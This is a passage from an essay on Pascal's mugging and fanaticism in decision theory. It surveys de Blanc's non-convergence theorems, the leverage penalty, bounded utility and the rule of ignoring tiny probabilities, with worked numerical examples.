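Solomonoff's method gives longer programs lower probability, regardless of how much time or memory they need to run. Lowering the probability for time and memory as well would make the mugger's enormous universe very improbable. Yudkowsky considered this in his original post and called it a hack, because it would also distort our other beliefs. A crude simulation of one human mind needs far less computing than a universe full of real galaxies, so we might have to conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

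### A sum with no total

Refusing to listen to muggers would not solve the problem, because someone who assigns priors by complexity has to consider every hypothesis of this kind, including the ones nobody has mentioned. Suppose each extra arrow in Knuth's notation adds ten bits to a hypothesis's description. At each step the credence falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the stakes grow from 3↑3 (27) to 3↑↑3 (about 7.6 trillion) and then to 3↑↑↑3. Each product of credence and stakes is larger than the one before, so the expected value does not converge. Ordinary prediction avoids this problem because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1, so the contributions of complicated hypotheses shrink along with their priors.

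A general result of this kind comes from de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. He represents the environment as an unknown function: the agent puts in a whole number and gets one back. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits the results.
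- A program can calculate a floor for these probabilities, meaning a positive number that is no higher than the probability of the function in question. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The agent's utility depends on the output, and its absolute size is always at least that of some computable function with no upper limit.

The expected utility of an input k that the agent has not tried is the sum, over all hypotheses f, of p(f) × U(f(k)), where p is probability and U is utility. De Blanc proves that this sum does not converge. Therefore, if a program can compute the utility function, expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded.

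The proof relies on a function B that no computable function can stay above for ever. If all possible programs are put in a list, B(n) is the largest output that any of the first n gives for the input k. If a computable function did stay above B, one could write a program whose output was too large for its own place on the list. For each n, De Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the data so far and gives an output whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value. Each hypothesis has a probability above the computable floor, and B(n) exceeds the reciprocal of that floor infinitely often. Whenever it does, the probability times the absolute utility is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

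A harsher complexity penalty therefore doesn't help. Even if we replaced 2⁻ᴷ with a prior that shrinks doubly or triply exponentially as programs get longer, B would still grow faster than the prior shrinks, because a program can compute any such penalty from the length of the hypothesis.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and receives perceptions. If the agent's utility is computable and has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent cannot compare paying the mugger with refusing.

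In both papers, utility depends only on what the agent receives from its environment. De Blanc considers this perhaps the most questionable assumption, because it is like caring about your perception of your family and friends instead of about the people themselves. The mugger's 3↑↑↑3 people live in simulations that his victim will never see, so the theorems do not strictly cover a victim who cares about those people for their own sake. The example with the arrows still applies, because the number of lives outgrows the complexity penalty whether or not anyone perceives those lives.

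### Few people can hold so much power

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty that grows with the stakes. On this view, you in particular are unlikely to be able to decide the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people, and the probability that you can falls in proportion to their number. Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty.

*Pascal's Muggle* argues by counting. Suppose someone is responsible for an event if they are one of at most ten people whose decisions brought it about, and at most ten such events determine what happens to any one person. Then at most 100 people can be responsible for any given person. In a population of a million, that makes at most 100 million pairs of a person and someone responsible for them. Anyone responsible for 100,000 people accounts for 100,000 of those pairs, so at most 1,000 people, or one in a thousand, can be responsible for that many. In general, the chance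 that a randomly chosen person is responsible for X others is at most 100/X. For 3↑↑↑3 people, the limit is 100 in 3↑↑↑3, even though that number can be written in a few symbols.

The same counting applies to a bystander who overhears the mugger, even though she would not be the one deciding the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people. If only a tiny fraction of people ever make such a decision, then only a tiny fraction ever stand next to someone who does, unless the crowds are enormous. This avoids the odd result that the bystander could believe the mugger while his victim could not.

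Some people think that no human should hold a credence as low as one in 3↑↑↑3, because nobody could make that many statements and be wrong only once. But a general tendency to make mistakes cannot justify raising the credence of every strange claim to, say, one in a trillion. Far more than a trillion such claims are mutually exclusive, so their credences would add up to more than 1.

### Evidence that is never enough

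Yudkowsky also saw a serious drawback. If you start with a low enough probability, even extraordinary evidence won't convince you. Suppose you tell the mugger that your chance of being able to save a googolplex of people is about one in a googolplex. If he then tore open the sky, in full view of people in the next street, and offered to rearrange the planets, that evidence would still be too weak for you to believe him.

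You are right, according to the leverage penalty. To reach even odds, you would need an experience that is a googolplex times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is not. No experience can be such strong evidence, because the chance that your neurons misfired and produced the whole scene is always higher than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls someone in this position a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels.

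Lowering the probability as the claimed stakes rise also causes problems in ordinary science. Suppose a colleague at your physics institute shows you simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex of minds, provided we do not destroy ourselves first. That would give people on Earth enormous leverage, so under this rule you have to reject the equations, no matter how well they fit. This is a stronger objection than the story of the mugger because nobody is trying to trick you.

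The penalty is much less drastic when the stakes are no larger than the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could one day support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that this future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. If each fate can have up to ten such turning points, the prior for being one of those humans is about

10¹¹ × 10 ÷ 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

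One bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸, so overcoming this prior takes roughly 226 bits. Yudkowsky notes that the eyes send the brain about a megabit every second. Hardly any of the beings in that future would see an ordinary room on Earth, so by looking around one you quickly get enough evidence to conclude that you are one of the early humans.

This calculation assumes that the large future is really at stake. The room would look the same if humanity were going to die out in a hundred years, with nothing beyond Earth at stake. Seeing the room therefore shows that you are an early human, but not that 10⁸⁰ centuries of life depend on early humans, and the penalty may still greatly lower the probability of that second claim. Yudkowsky himself worried that the proposal might have crazy implications for reasoning about one's place among all observers.

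He estimates that a lifetime of experience could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of 10 to the power 10²⁶ at the very most. A googolplex and 3↑↑↑3 are both far larger.

### Paying a man you do not believe

A person who can never be convinced may still be persuaded to pay. Let N be the number of lives on offer and 1/N your prior. The sky then opens, which you would have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance this morning, but which is unsurprising if the mugger is what he says he is. Your credence rises to at least 10⁹/N, and the expected number of lives saved is

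(10⁹ ÷ N) × N = 10⁹

So you hand over the five dollars, still almost certain that he is lying. N has dropped out of the calculation, so only the strength of the evidence matters. Yudkowsky considers this less stupid than ignoring a hole in the sky, but he is uneasy about someone who pays for a benefit they think almost certainly isn't real.

If the sky did open, Yudkowsky would prefer to admit that his prior had been wrong. The mugger replies that if you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance of the sky opening, and would then give his story a credence of 1 in 100, consistency requires your credence to be at least 1 in 100 billion already. Multiplying that by N gives an immense number. Yudkowsky accepts that he is being inconsistent. He argues that a mind with limited computing power cannot work out everything its assumptions imply, so it has to be able to revise them when something it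 had practically ruled out happens, but it does not have to revise them after merely imagining such an event.

That may be sensible behaviour for a limited mind. But it means the leverage penalty no longer determines what to believe in the cases Hanson proposed it for, and Yudkowsky concedes that this part of his proposal is underspecified.

### Combining the two penalties

The leverage penalty is too weak by itself when there is no evidence. With a prior of 1/N, an offer to save N lives always saves one life in expectation. Five dollars for a life is much less than the $2,000 that the bednets cost in Dyson's Wager. In Yudkowsky's version, the victim offers a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives, which is 500 times more probable and so still saves one life in expectation. The sum of expected lives over all hypotheses also fails to converge, because every possible N adds another life.

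Yudkowsky's solution is to apply both penalties. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits, his offer is worth about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a life, and naming a larger number does not increase its value. Each hypothesis contributes roughly 2⁻ᴷ to the sum, and with Solomonoff's weights these contributions sum to at most 1, so the total converges. This is compatible with de Blanc's theorem, which assumes that a program can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis. Under the combined penalty, the probability depends on the stakes, which no program can calculate for every hypothesis because no program can determine in general which calculations will finish.

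The combination also requires more evidence before the victim pays. Evidence that favors the mugger's claim by a billion to one raises the value of the offer from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹¹ of a life, so the victim should keep his money even after the sky opens. He should pay only once the mugger has supplied about 332 bits of evidence. That is a lot, but a person could observe that much if we set aside the possibility of hallucination.

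The counting argument behind the leverage penalty assumes that there is a limit to how much can happen to one person. One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* tried to get around this argument with an example that uses very small harms. A mugger runs simulations of human civilization one after another, and in each he makes a few people the same offer. For $5, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets the offer, so it is not very improbable that you are one of them, yet a googolplex of specks depends on your answer.

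This example does not quite work, because the offer cannot be as common as the story requires, at least if the people in the simulations live ordinary lives. If nearly everyone refuses, each later simulation receives a speck for every refusal in the googolplex of simulations before it. Even shared among ten billion people, that is more dust than anyone could encounter in a lifetime.

A single very long life is a bigger problem for a penalty based on the number of people affected. Bostrom's mugger offered 10¹⁸ happy days to Pascal alone, and another mugger might threaten to keep his victim alive and in pain for 3↑↑↑3 years. The penalty has no effect in either case, because only one person's fate is at stake and being able to affect one person is not unusual.

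The natural repair is to count stretches of life instead, as Yudkowsky does when he measures the future in centuries. Of the 10¹⁸ days on offer, Pascal can spend only one deciding about the rest, so we lower his credence by a further factor of 10¹⁸. The promise is then worth

10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁸ × 10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶ utils

and he should keep the wallet, which is worth 1. But this requires Pascal to treat today as a random draw from all the days he might ever live. That is a much stranger assumption than treating himself as one person among many, and he remembers enough of his life to know that today is near its beginning.

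### Choosing beliefs to suit a decision rule

Even if the combined penalty gave the right answer in every case, it might be the wrong kind of solution, because our credences should reflect how the world probably is. The fact that a calculation would otherwise break down is not evidence about how many people live in other universes. One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* asked why decision theory should restrict which physical theories we may believe. Another called the leverage penalty a patch for a theory of belief and a theory of choice that plainly do not work together.

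Hanson's counting argument partly answers this complaint. It rests on a claim about the world, that few people can each control the fates of very many, which you could accept without calculating an expected value. It also avoids the mistake of dismissing dangers because they are terrible. The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere were in an unusual position, with a few billion lives at stake. But that corresponds to a penalty of only about 32 bits, and their surroundings gave them far more than 32 bits of evidence about who and where they were.

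The leverage penalty can also be connected to the complexity penalty. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post proposed counting the information needed to locate a person within their universe, as well as the information needed to describe the universe. Picking out one person among N takes about log₂ N bits, which gives a penalty of 2^(−log₂ N), or 1/N. The commenter used this to decide how much each person's welfare should count, not how likely the mugger's story is, but the arithmetic is the same. If complexity is a good reason to lower the prior of a universe, it may also be a reason to lower the prior of occupying one special place in it.

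Yudkowsky tried to describe a reality in which the combined penalty would give the true frequencies. In it, every mathematically possible universe exists to a degree that depends on its simplicity, and each universe's degree of reality is divided among all its parts. He wanted to show that the two penalties are consistent with each other. This does not establish that we live in such a reality, and some readers objected that nobody could ever test the idea.

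A defender can also point out that nobody has a neutral proof that simpler hypotheses are more likely. We assume they are because we could learn nothing from experience without some such assumption, and a person who cannot compare any two actions seems to be in an equally bad position. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a preference for simplicity has no obvious substitute, whereas several other changes would make expected values converge. De Blanc mentions using a smaller set of hypotheses or a utility function that no program can compute, and suggests that the simplest approach may be to leave the prior alone and bound utility.

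## Putting a ceiling on value

De Blanc suggests limiting the value of what the mugger can offer, without changing Pascal's credence. If there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, a small enough chance of even the best outcome is worth less than a wallet. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls this view Boundedness. On this view, there is some number M such that the utility of every outcome lies between −M and M.

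### The devil's tickets on a flattening curve

A simple function with a ceiling gives n happy years the value

v(n) = n / (n + k)

Every additional year raises the value, but the value never reaches 1. The constant k is the number of years whose value is half the ceiling. If k is 100, then 100 years are worth 0.5 and a million years are worth 0.9999. The table applies this function to the devil's tickets.

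| Swaps accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works | Value of the years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 0.5000 | 0.4990 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9901 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9990 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9999 | 0.9939 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ | just under 1 | less than 10⁻²¹ |

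With this function, the best choice is to accept five swaps and refuse the sixth, because a million years is too small an improvement on 100,000 to make up for a 0.1% drop in probability. A swap is worth taking only while your ticket is for fewer than 899,000 years.

The function also limits what you should pay for a long shot. A chance p of any prize is worth less than p, because no prize is worth as much as 1. You should therefore never give up x sure years for it if x/(x + k) is at least p, which means that your price is always below

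pk / (1 − p)

If value is capped at k, the most someone should give up for a tiny probability p of any prize is almost exactly p times k. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 10⁻¹⁶. If k is 100 years of happy life, Pascal should give up less than a millionth of a second of happy life for the offer, and his wallet is worth a day.

### Why a ceiling rules out fanaticism

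Someone who ranks options by expected value rejects fanaticism if and only if they believe value has a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas give a short proof. Let x be a sure payoff with positive value, and let y be the prize in a gamble that succeeds with probability p.

1. The gamble is better than the sure payoff exactly when p × v(y) is greater than v(x), or in other words when v(y) is greater than v(x)/p.
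2. If value has no ceiling, some finite y meets this condition for any x and p, so fanaticism is true.
3. If value has a ceiling M, no y meets the condition once p is below v(x)/M, so fanaticism is false.

The same proof works if utility has a ceiling but value does not. You can think that the trillionth life saved is as good as the first and still use a utility function that flattens out, which amounts to a strong aversion to risk. One suggestion in the online discussion *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* is to maximize the expected arctangent of everyone's total welfare. The arctangent always rises but stays between about −1.57 and 1.57.

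### Reasons to believe in a ceiling

A ceiling is most plausible within a single life. Someone who has already lived ten billion happy years may have little left to gain from another, if only because a finite mind must eventually repeat itself. Beckstead and Thomas, who are sceptical of this view, cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for its classic statement. Even if the view is right, it helps Bostrom's Pascal, who was offered happy days for himself, more than it helps someone asked to save other people, because the billionth person saved has as much to lose as the first.

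Another argument for a ceiling is that it makes expected values converge. Probabilities sum to 1, so if every outcome has a value between −M and M, every option's expected value lies in that range too. If the St Petersburg game pays out in happy years and k is 100, playing it is worth about as much as 6.6 happy years for certain.

The ceiling also removes a puzzle about the game. Without a ceiling, the game is better than any prize it can give, so you would want to trade whatever you won for another turn, even though a second turn is no better than the first was before you played. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either has a version of this problem or violates an even more basic principle, that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every case. With the ceiling, you would trade a prize of two or four years for another turn and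 keep a prize of eight or more.

Decision theorists have a further reason to accept a ceiling. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility. Under one of these conditions, Continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Kosonen explains why Continuity requires a ceiling on utility. Without one, we could take an endless series of prizes, each at least twice as good as the one before, and build a lottery with infinite expected utility, like the St Petersburg game. Let A be that lottery, B something modestly good and C nothing. Any gamble with a positive chance of A then has infinite expected utility, so none is worse than B, and Continuity fails.

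This argument needs lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. A commenter on the post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* replies that utility needs no ceiling as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for the expected utility sums to converge. But lotteries whose sums diverge are hard to exclude. In one of Kosonen's examples, the mugger promises a ½ chance of helping two orphans, a ¼ chance of helping four, and so on. If you have any positive credence in his honesty and your utility has no ceiling, paying him has infinite expected utility.

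### Caution near the ceiling

A ceiling on value has strange implications for people who are close to it. With k at 100, someone who is sure of ten billion happy years should refuse to trade them for 10⁸⁰ if the trade carries a one-in-ten-million risk of losing everything.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a case with ordinary probabilities. A fair coin gives you ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You can raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. If the value of ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling, you should decline. With k at 100, and misery counting as heavily as happiness, you would accept one extra second but decline more than about 32 seconds. The moral version is harder to accept, because you would be turning down a chance of a vast number of additional happy lives to spare one more person a headache.

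Even a theory with a ceiling on value can recommend long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, historians in a utopia have good evidence that life was always wonderful, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Suppose total welfare is a billion times k if the historians are right and k if they are wrong. A small benefit then adds about 10¹⁷ times more value if they are wrong. If the chance of a conspiracy is one in a million, then under such a theory it is better to help one person only if there was a conspiracy than to give ten billion people the same help only if there was none.

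Defenders of a ceiling can answer some of these objections the way defenders of fanaticism do, by doubting our intuitions about numbers as large as 10⁸⁰. That answer doesn't help with the utopia, where the benefits are small and familiar and the theory still implies neglecting almost everyone.

### A floor under suffering

Boundedness also implies a limit on how bad things can get, which is harder to believe. Beckstead and Thomas see no sign that additional years of a bad life become less bad as they accumulate.

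Suppose n years of suffering have the value −n/(n + k), again with k at 100. Someone who faces ten billion years of suffering should then accept a gamble that almost certainly extends the suffering to 10⁸⁰ years, in return for a one-in-ten-million chance of escape. In a case from Kosonen that involves other people, a coin toss creates a large number of unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. When the value of the heads outcome is already near the floor, it can be an improvement to create vastly more unhappy lives on heads in return for giving a second person a lollipop on tails.

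A ceiling on value doesn't stop Yudkowsky's mugger, because he threatens harm. Unless value also has a floor, he can always threaten something bad enough to outweigh a fixed credence in his powers, and his victim has to pay. Continuity also requires a floor, for the same reason it requires a ceiling.

### Choosing the ceiling and the zero point

The formula doesn't determine k. If k is 100 years, you stop trading with the devil at 100,000 years, but if it were a million times larger, you would stop at 100 billion years.

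The choice also depends on where you set the zero point. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain or take a 60% chance of saving 2,000, and k is 1,000 lives. Counting from zero, the sure rescue is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.4. If you also count a million people whom earlier doctors saved, the curve is almost straight over the next 2,000 lives, so the gamble is better because it saves 1,200 people on average. If you count everything that has ever happened, your choice depends on remote events, as in the Egyptology argument. If you count only from now, the curve restarts with every decision, so saving 1,000 people on each of two days is worth more than saving 2,000 at once.

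A defender of a ceiling can say that your preferences determine it. If you wouldn't trade a sure year of life for a one-in-a-million chance at any prize, however large, then your ceiling is at most a million times the value of that year. This makes the ceiling less arbitrary, but because it is derived from your refusal to gamble, it can't also be your reason for refusing.

### Mugging someone who has a ceiling

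A ceiling on value limits what a mugger can get but doesn't reduce it to nothing. Kosonen points out that a person with bounded utility would pay some amount for any promise the mugger makes, because even a tiny chance of getting close to the ceiling has some value.

Suppose a donor thinks that $2,000 saves a life, and sets the ceiling k at a trillion lives. If she thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that a mugger is honest, no promise he makes can be worth more to her than a thousandth of a life, or $2. If she puts the chance at one in a trillion, he can get almost $2,000. With k at 10²⁰ lives, he could get about $200 million even at the 1 in 10¹⁵ chance, which is why Kosonen warns that a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that seem fanatical.

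Muggers who repeat the same offer might eventually take everything a person has. A single mugger may find this difficult, because if he is honest, the person's first payment has already secured nearly all the value there is, so paying again would add little. A series of strangers could take more if each one's honesty is independent of the others'.

The donor could lower her ceiling, but then she would begin to undervalue large rescues. A ceiling of a trillion lives is a reasonable compromise if she counts from now, because she would value saving eight billion people at only about 1% less than eight billion times the value of saving one. But no future, however large, could then be worth much more to her than a trillion lives. She also has to be confident that value has a ceiling.

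### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen's own objection is to combining bounded utility with the total view of what makes outcomes good. If there is no limit to how many people might exist, total welfare has no limit either, so bounded utility must be a curved function of total welfare. This leads to conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if, before the uncertainty is resolved, it is at least as good a prospect for everyone and better for someone.

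The following numbers illustrate her argument. Let the utility of a total welfare W be W/(W + 100), and suppose that the same formula gives Alice's utility from her own welfare. The safe option gives her 100 units whatever happens. The risky option gives her 250 if a coin lands heads and 50 if tails. The safe option is worth 0.50 to her and the risky one 0.52, so the risky option is better for her. Now add other people, whom the choice doesn't affect. Their welfare totals 900 if the coin lands heads and zero if tails.

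| Option | Total welfare on heads | Total welfare on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Risky | 1,150 | 50 | 0.63 |

The theory now implies that the safe option is better, even though it is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else. Her possible gain hardly counts because it comes when the world is already close to the ceiling, while her possible loss counts in full because it comes when the world has little welfare.

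The problem arises whatever Alice's attitude to risk. Suppose a bet is equally likely to raise or lower her welfare by some fixed amount. If the bet is at least as good for her as no bet, ex ante Pareto requires it to be at least as good overall, however much welfare the rest of the world contains. Each further increase of that size in total welfare must then add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility has no ceiling. If declining the bet is at least as good for her, the same reasoning applied to decreases in welfare shows that utility has no floor. A theory with both a ceiling and a floor must therefore violate ex ante Pareto in some cases.

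One reply is that the principle is defective. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we identify that person. Suppose a policy will give the older of two twins ten units and take eight from the younger, and nobody knows which twin is older. Both have a favourable prospect if we identify them by name, but if we identify them as "the older twin" and "the younger twin", the younger is certain to lose. Without a rule about which labels to use, the principle gives inconsistent results. This is a real difficulty, but it probably does not rescue the bounded theory, because Alice is the only person affected in her case and any usable rule would presumably let us call her Alice.

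Another way to cap value is to rank outcomes by average welfare instead of total welfare. If each person's welfare has a limit, the average has one too, so there is no need for a curve that flattens as total welfare grows. But on this view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, because their welfare counts toward the average. The view can also imply that adding a few miserable people to the world is better than adding many moderately happy ones.

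Kosonen thinks these conflicts weaken the case for a ceiling as an alternative to fanaticism, and suggests they may indirectly support ignoring tiny probabilities instead. But ignoring tiny probabilities also violates ex ante Pareto, so her more careful claim is that the principle gives no reason to prefer a ceiling to that approach.

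## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Someone who thinks value has no upper limit can still ignore the mugger's promise by treating any probability below some threshold as zero when deciding.

### Bernoulli, Buffon and the man of fifty-six

The proposal to ignore very small probabilities is almost as old as the St Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that very improbable cases should be "neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expected value. The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert took a similar view, distinguishing what is metaphysically possible from what is physically possible. He thought it was metaphysically but not physically possible for a coin to land tails a hundred times running.

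In 1777, the naturalist Buffon proposed that we may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that a healthy man of 56 ignores the possibility of dying within the next 24 hours, although the odds against it in mortality tables were only 10,189 to 1. In the St Petersburg game, Buffon's threshold removes every prize that takes more than 13 flips, which makes the game worth about $13. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Kosonen explains that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which Condorcet thought would worry nobody.

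Buffon infers what people may reasonably ignore from what they do ignore, so he must also assume that everyday reactions to risk are rational. The man may instead be calm about the chance of dying today because he can do very little about it. If a one-cent pill removed that chance, he might well take it.

A threshold as high as Buffon's is also easy to exploit. A reader of an online post imagined an inverse lottery with 10,000 participants, in which one person, chosen at random, has to pay $20,000 and everyone else receives $1. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance would take a ticket to get the dollar, and the organiser would make a profit of $10,001.

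### A permission and a requirement

Two philosophers revived the view in the last decade or so. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that for every lottery there is some probability so low that you need not consider outcomes less likely than that. His argument is that under decision theory we already ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and nobody can be required to follow a rule with infinite precision. A carpenter who has to cut a board one metre long has done so even if the board is a fraction of a millimetre too long. Likewise, Smith thinks, a person who ignores outcomes with probabilities within some small distance of zero has followed the rule about zero.

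Smith lets the threshold differ between lotteries, because a person who used a single threshold for all lotteries might ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events. After removing the unlikely outcomes, he scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.

Smith concludes only that ignoring very small probabilities is permissible, so someone who considers every outcome and pays a fortune for the St Petersburg game has made no mistake by his standard. The comparison with measurement can also be used against him, because how much error we tolerate usually depends on what is at stake. An error of a hair's breadth doesn't matter in a shelf but may be a serious fault in a jet engine. If 10¹⁸ happy days are at stake, a critic can say that rounding 10⁻¹⁶ down to zero is no longer a small error.

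In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that in some situations people who maximize expected utility will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and near death. He concludes that we are required to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, but he allows other people to choose differently within reason. By his threshold, Pascal should refuse the mugger, because he gives the mugger's promise a chance of only 1 in 10 quadrillion. If he had given it a chance of 1 in a quadrillion, he would have had to hand over his wallet.

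Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues for rounding down on different grounds, because our evidence is often too coarse to determine a very small probability. This reason applies to the mugger but not to a lottery whose odds are known to be exactly one in a quadrillion, so it supports a narrower rule than Monton's.

### A threshold set by a lifetime

Monton's complaint is about how a life is likely to go, so one might try to work out the threshold from the length of a life. Kaj Sotala does this in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, starting from the premise that nobody lives long enough for extreme long shots to average out.

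Sotala therefore proposes ignoring a probability p if

N × p < 1

where N is the number of deals with that probability that you could make in your life. He illustrates the rule with an agent who has 1,000 units of time and must choose one kind of bet to repeat.

| Bet | Time per bet | Chance of paying off | Expected number of payoffs | Expected utility per bet | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
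| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 333 | 2 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | about 3 in a trillion | unimaginably large | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 20 | 4,000 |

Ordinary expected value favours B. Sotala's rule favours C, which is still something of a long shot but should pay off about twice.

Under this proposal, people in danger of dying soon should ignore more long shots than people in safe societies, who might reasonably spend something on an unlikely benefit such as cryonics (freezing one's body in the hope of later revival). Sotala finds that surprising but sensible. He is less sure whose lifetime should set the threshold. If we count the deals open to eight billion people instead of one, the threshold falls by a factor of eight billion, and we can no longer ignore many of the long shots.

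He also admits that requiring at least one expected payoff is probably too strict. Most people will have less than one serious car crash in their lives, so the rule seems to imply that they shouldn't wear seat belts. He could instead ignore only what he expects to happen less than, say, 0.001 times, but one reader objected that this excludes the mugger by fiat.

Another reader suggested counting crashes, fires and similar disasters together, since a person may well expect to suffer at least one of them. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly argues that people wear seat belts and helmets to reduce an overall risk that is not tiny, so the habit does not show that they would make any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of something vast. That seems right about seat belts, but it means that whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on which other risks we group it with. This is the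 main technical difficulty for every simple threshold.

### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Suppose a job carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and your threshold is 1 in 100,000. The risk is ten times the threshold, so you take it into account. Now make a list of the ways the job could kill you, such as a fall from the ladder or a shock from the wiring. If there are 100 of them, each with a probability of one in a million, then

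100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000

Every item on the list is below the threshold, so if you consider them one at a time, you ignore them all and treat the job as perfectly safe, even though the job itself hasn't changed.

Any outcome has a probability below the threshold if it is described in enough detail. A deck of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, so whatever order a shuffle produces was far less likely than Pascal's mugger telling the truth. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories that ignore improbable states of the world can't avoid depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

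Treating equally good or bad outcomes as the same solves the problem only when the outcomes are exactly equal in value. If the 100 deaths are equally bad, they count as one outcome, and the risk is back above the threshold. If they differ even slightly in how bad they are, for example because some are slower than others, they become 100 separate outcomes again. Beckstead and Thomas give an extreme case, a prospect of some randomly chosen length of happy life between zero and one year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so the rule ignores every possible outcome.

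Even when the outcomes are clearly distinct, ignoring the improbable ones can lead you to choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. The following example from Kosonen uses a threshold of 3%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple.

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

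B pays at least as much as A in every case and $90 more in one of them. With A, the chance of $100 is 1%, so you ignore it and scale up the rest:

(0.50 ÷ 0.99) × $10 ≈ $5.05

With B, the chance of $100 is 2%, which you also ignore:

(0.49 ÷ 0.98) × $10 = $5.00

The rule therefore recommends A. B improves one of A's $10 prizes, but the improved prize falls among the outcomes you ignore, so B seems worse. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties does not help, because A and B are not tied.

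We could instead ignore improbable states and compare the options in the states that remain. In the example above, this means ignoring both 1% columns. A and B then tie, although the ignored columns favour B. Kosonen shows that if we compare options two at a time like this, our preferences can form a cycle. For example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the threshold is now 2%. The first option pays $1,000 only if the number is 1 or 2. The second always pays $10. The third pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

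The first option beats the second, because its 2% chance just reaches the threshold and has an expected value of $20. The second beats the third, because we ignore the 1% chance of $1,000 and compare $10 with $1. But the third beats the first. They pay different amounts on the number 2, so we have to treat 1 and 2 as separate states. Each is too improbable to count, so we compare $1 from the third option with nothing from the first.

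### Cutting off the tails

A better repair starts by ordering all the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best. An outcome is in the left tail if the chance of getting something that bad or worse is below the threshold, and in the right tail if the chance of something that good or better is below it. Tail discounting, as Beckstead and Thomas call it, is the view that we should ignore both tails except to break ties. If only part of an outcome's probability falls in a tail, we ignore only that part.

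This solves the problem of the dangerous job. However finely we describe the 100 deaths, they all sit together at the bad end of the range, with a total probability of 1 in 10,000. Cutting off the worst 1 in 100,000 removes a tenth of that risk and leaves the rest. It also solves the problem with A and B. After we cut 3% from each end, both options are worth

(0.48 ÷ 0.94) × $10 ≈ $5.11

and the tie-breaker favours B.

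Beckstead and Thomas note that tail discounting is an extreme form of Buchak's theory of risk. In this form, her function r(p) is almost 0 until p reaches the threshold, and almost 1 once p is within the same distance of certainty. Arguments for her theory therefore give tail discounting some support.

One problem is the abrupt change at the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1.01 in 100,000 chance of curing a single headache is better than a 0.99 in 100,000 chance of saving every human life, because the second chance lies entirely within the ignored tail. Wilkinson's argument from Scale Independence implies a jump of this kind.

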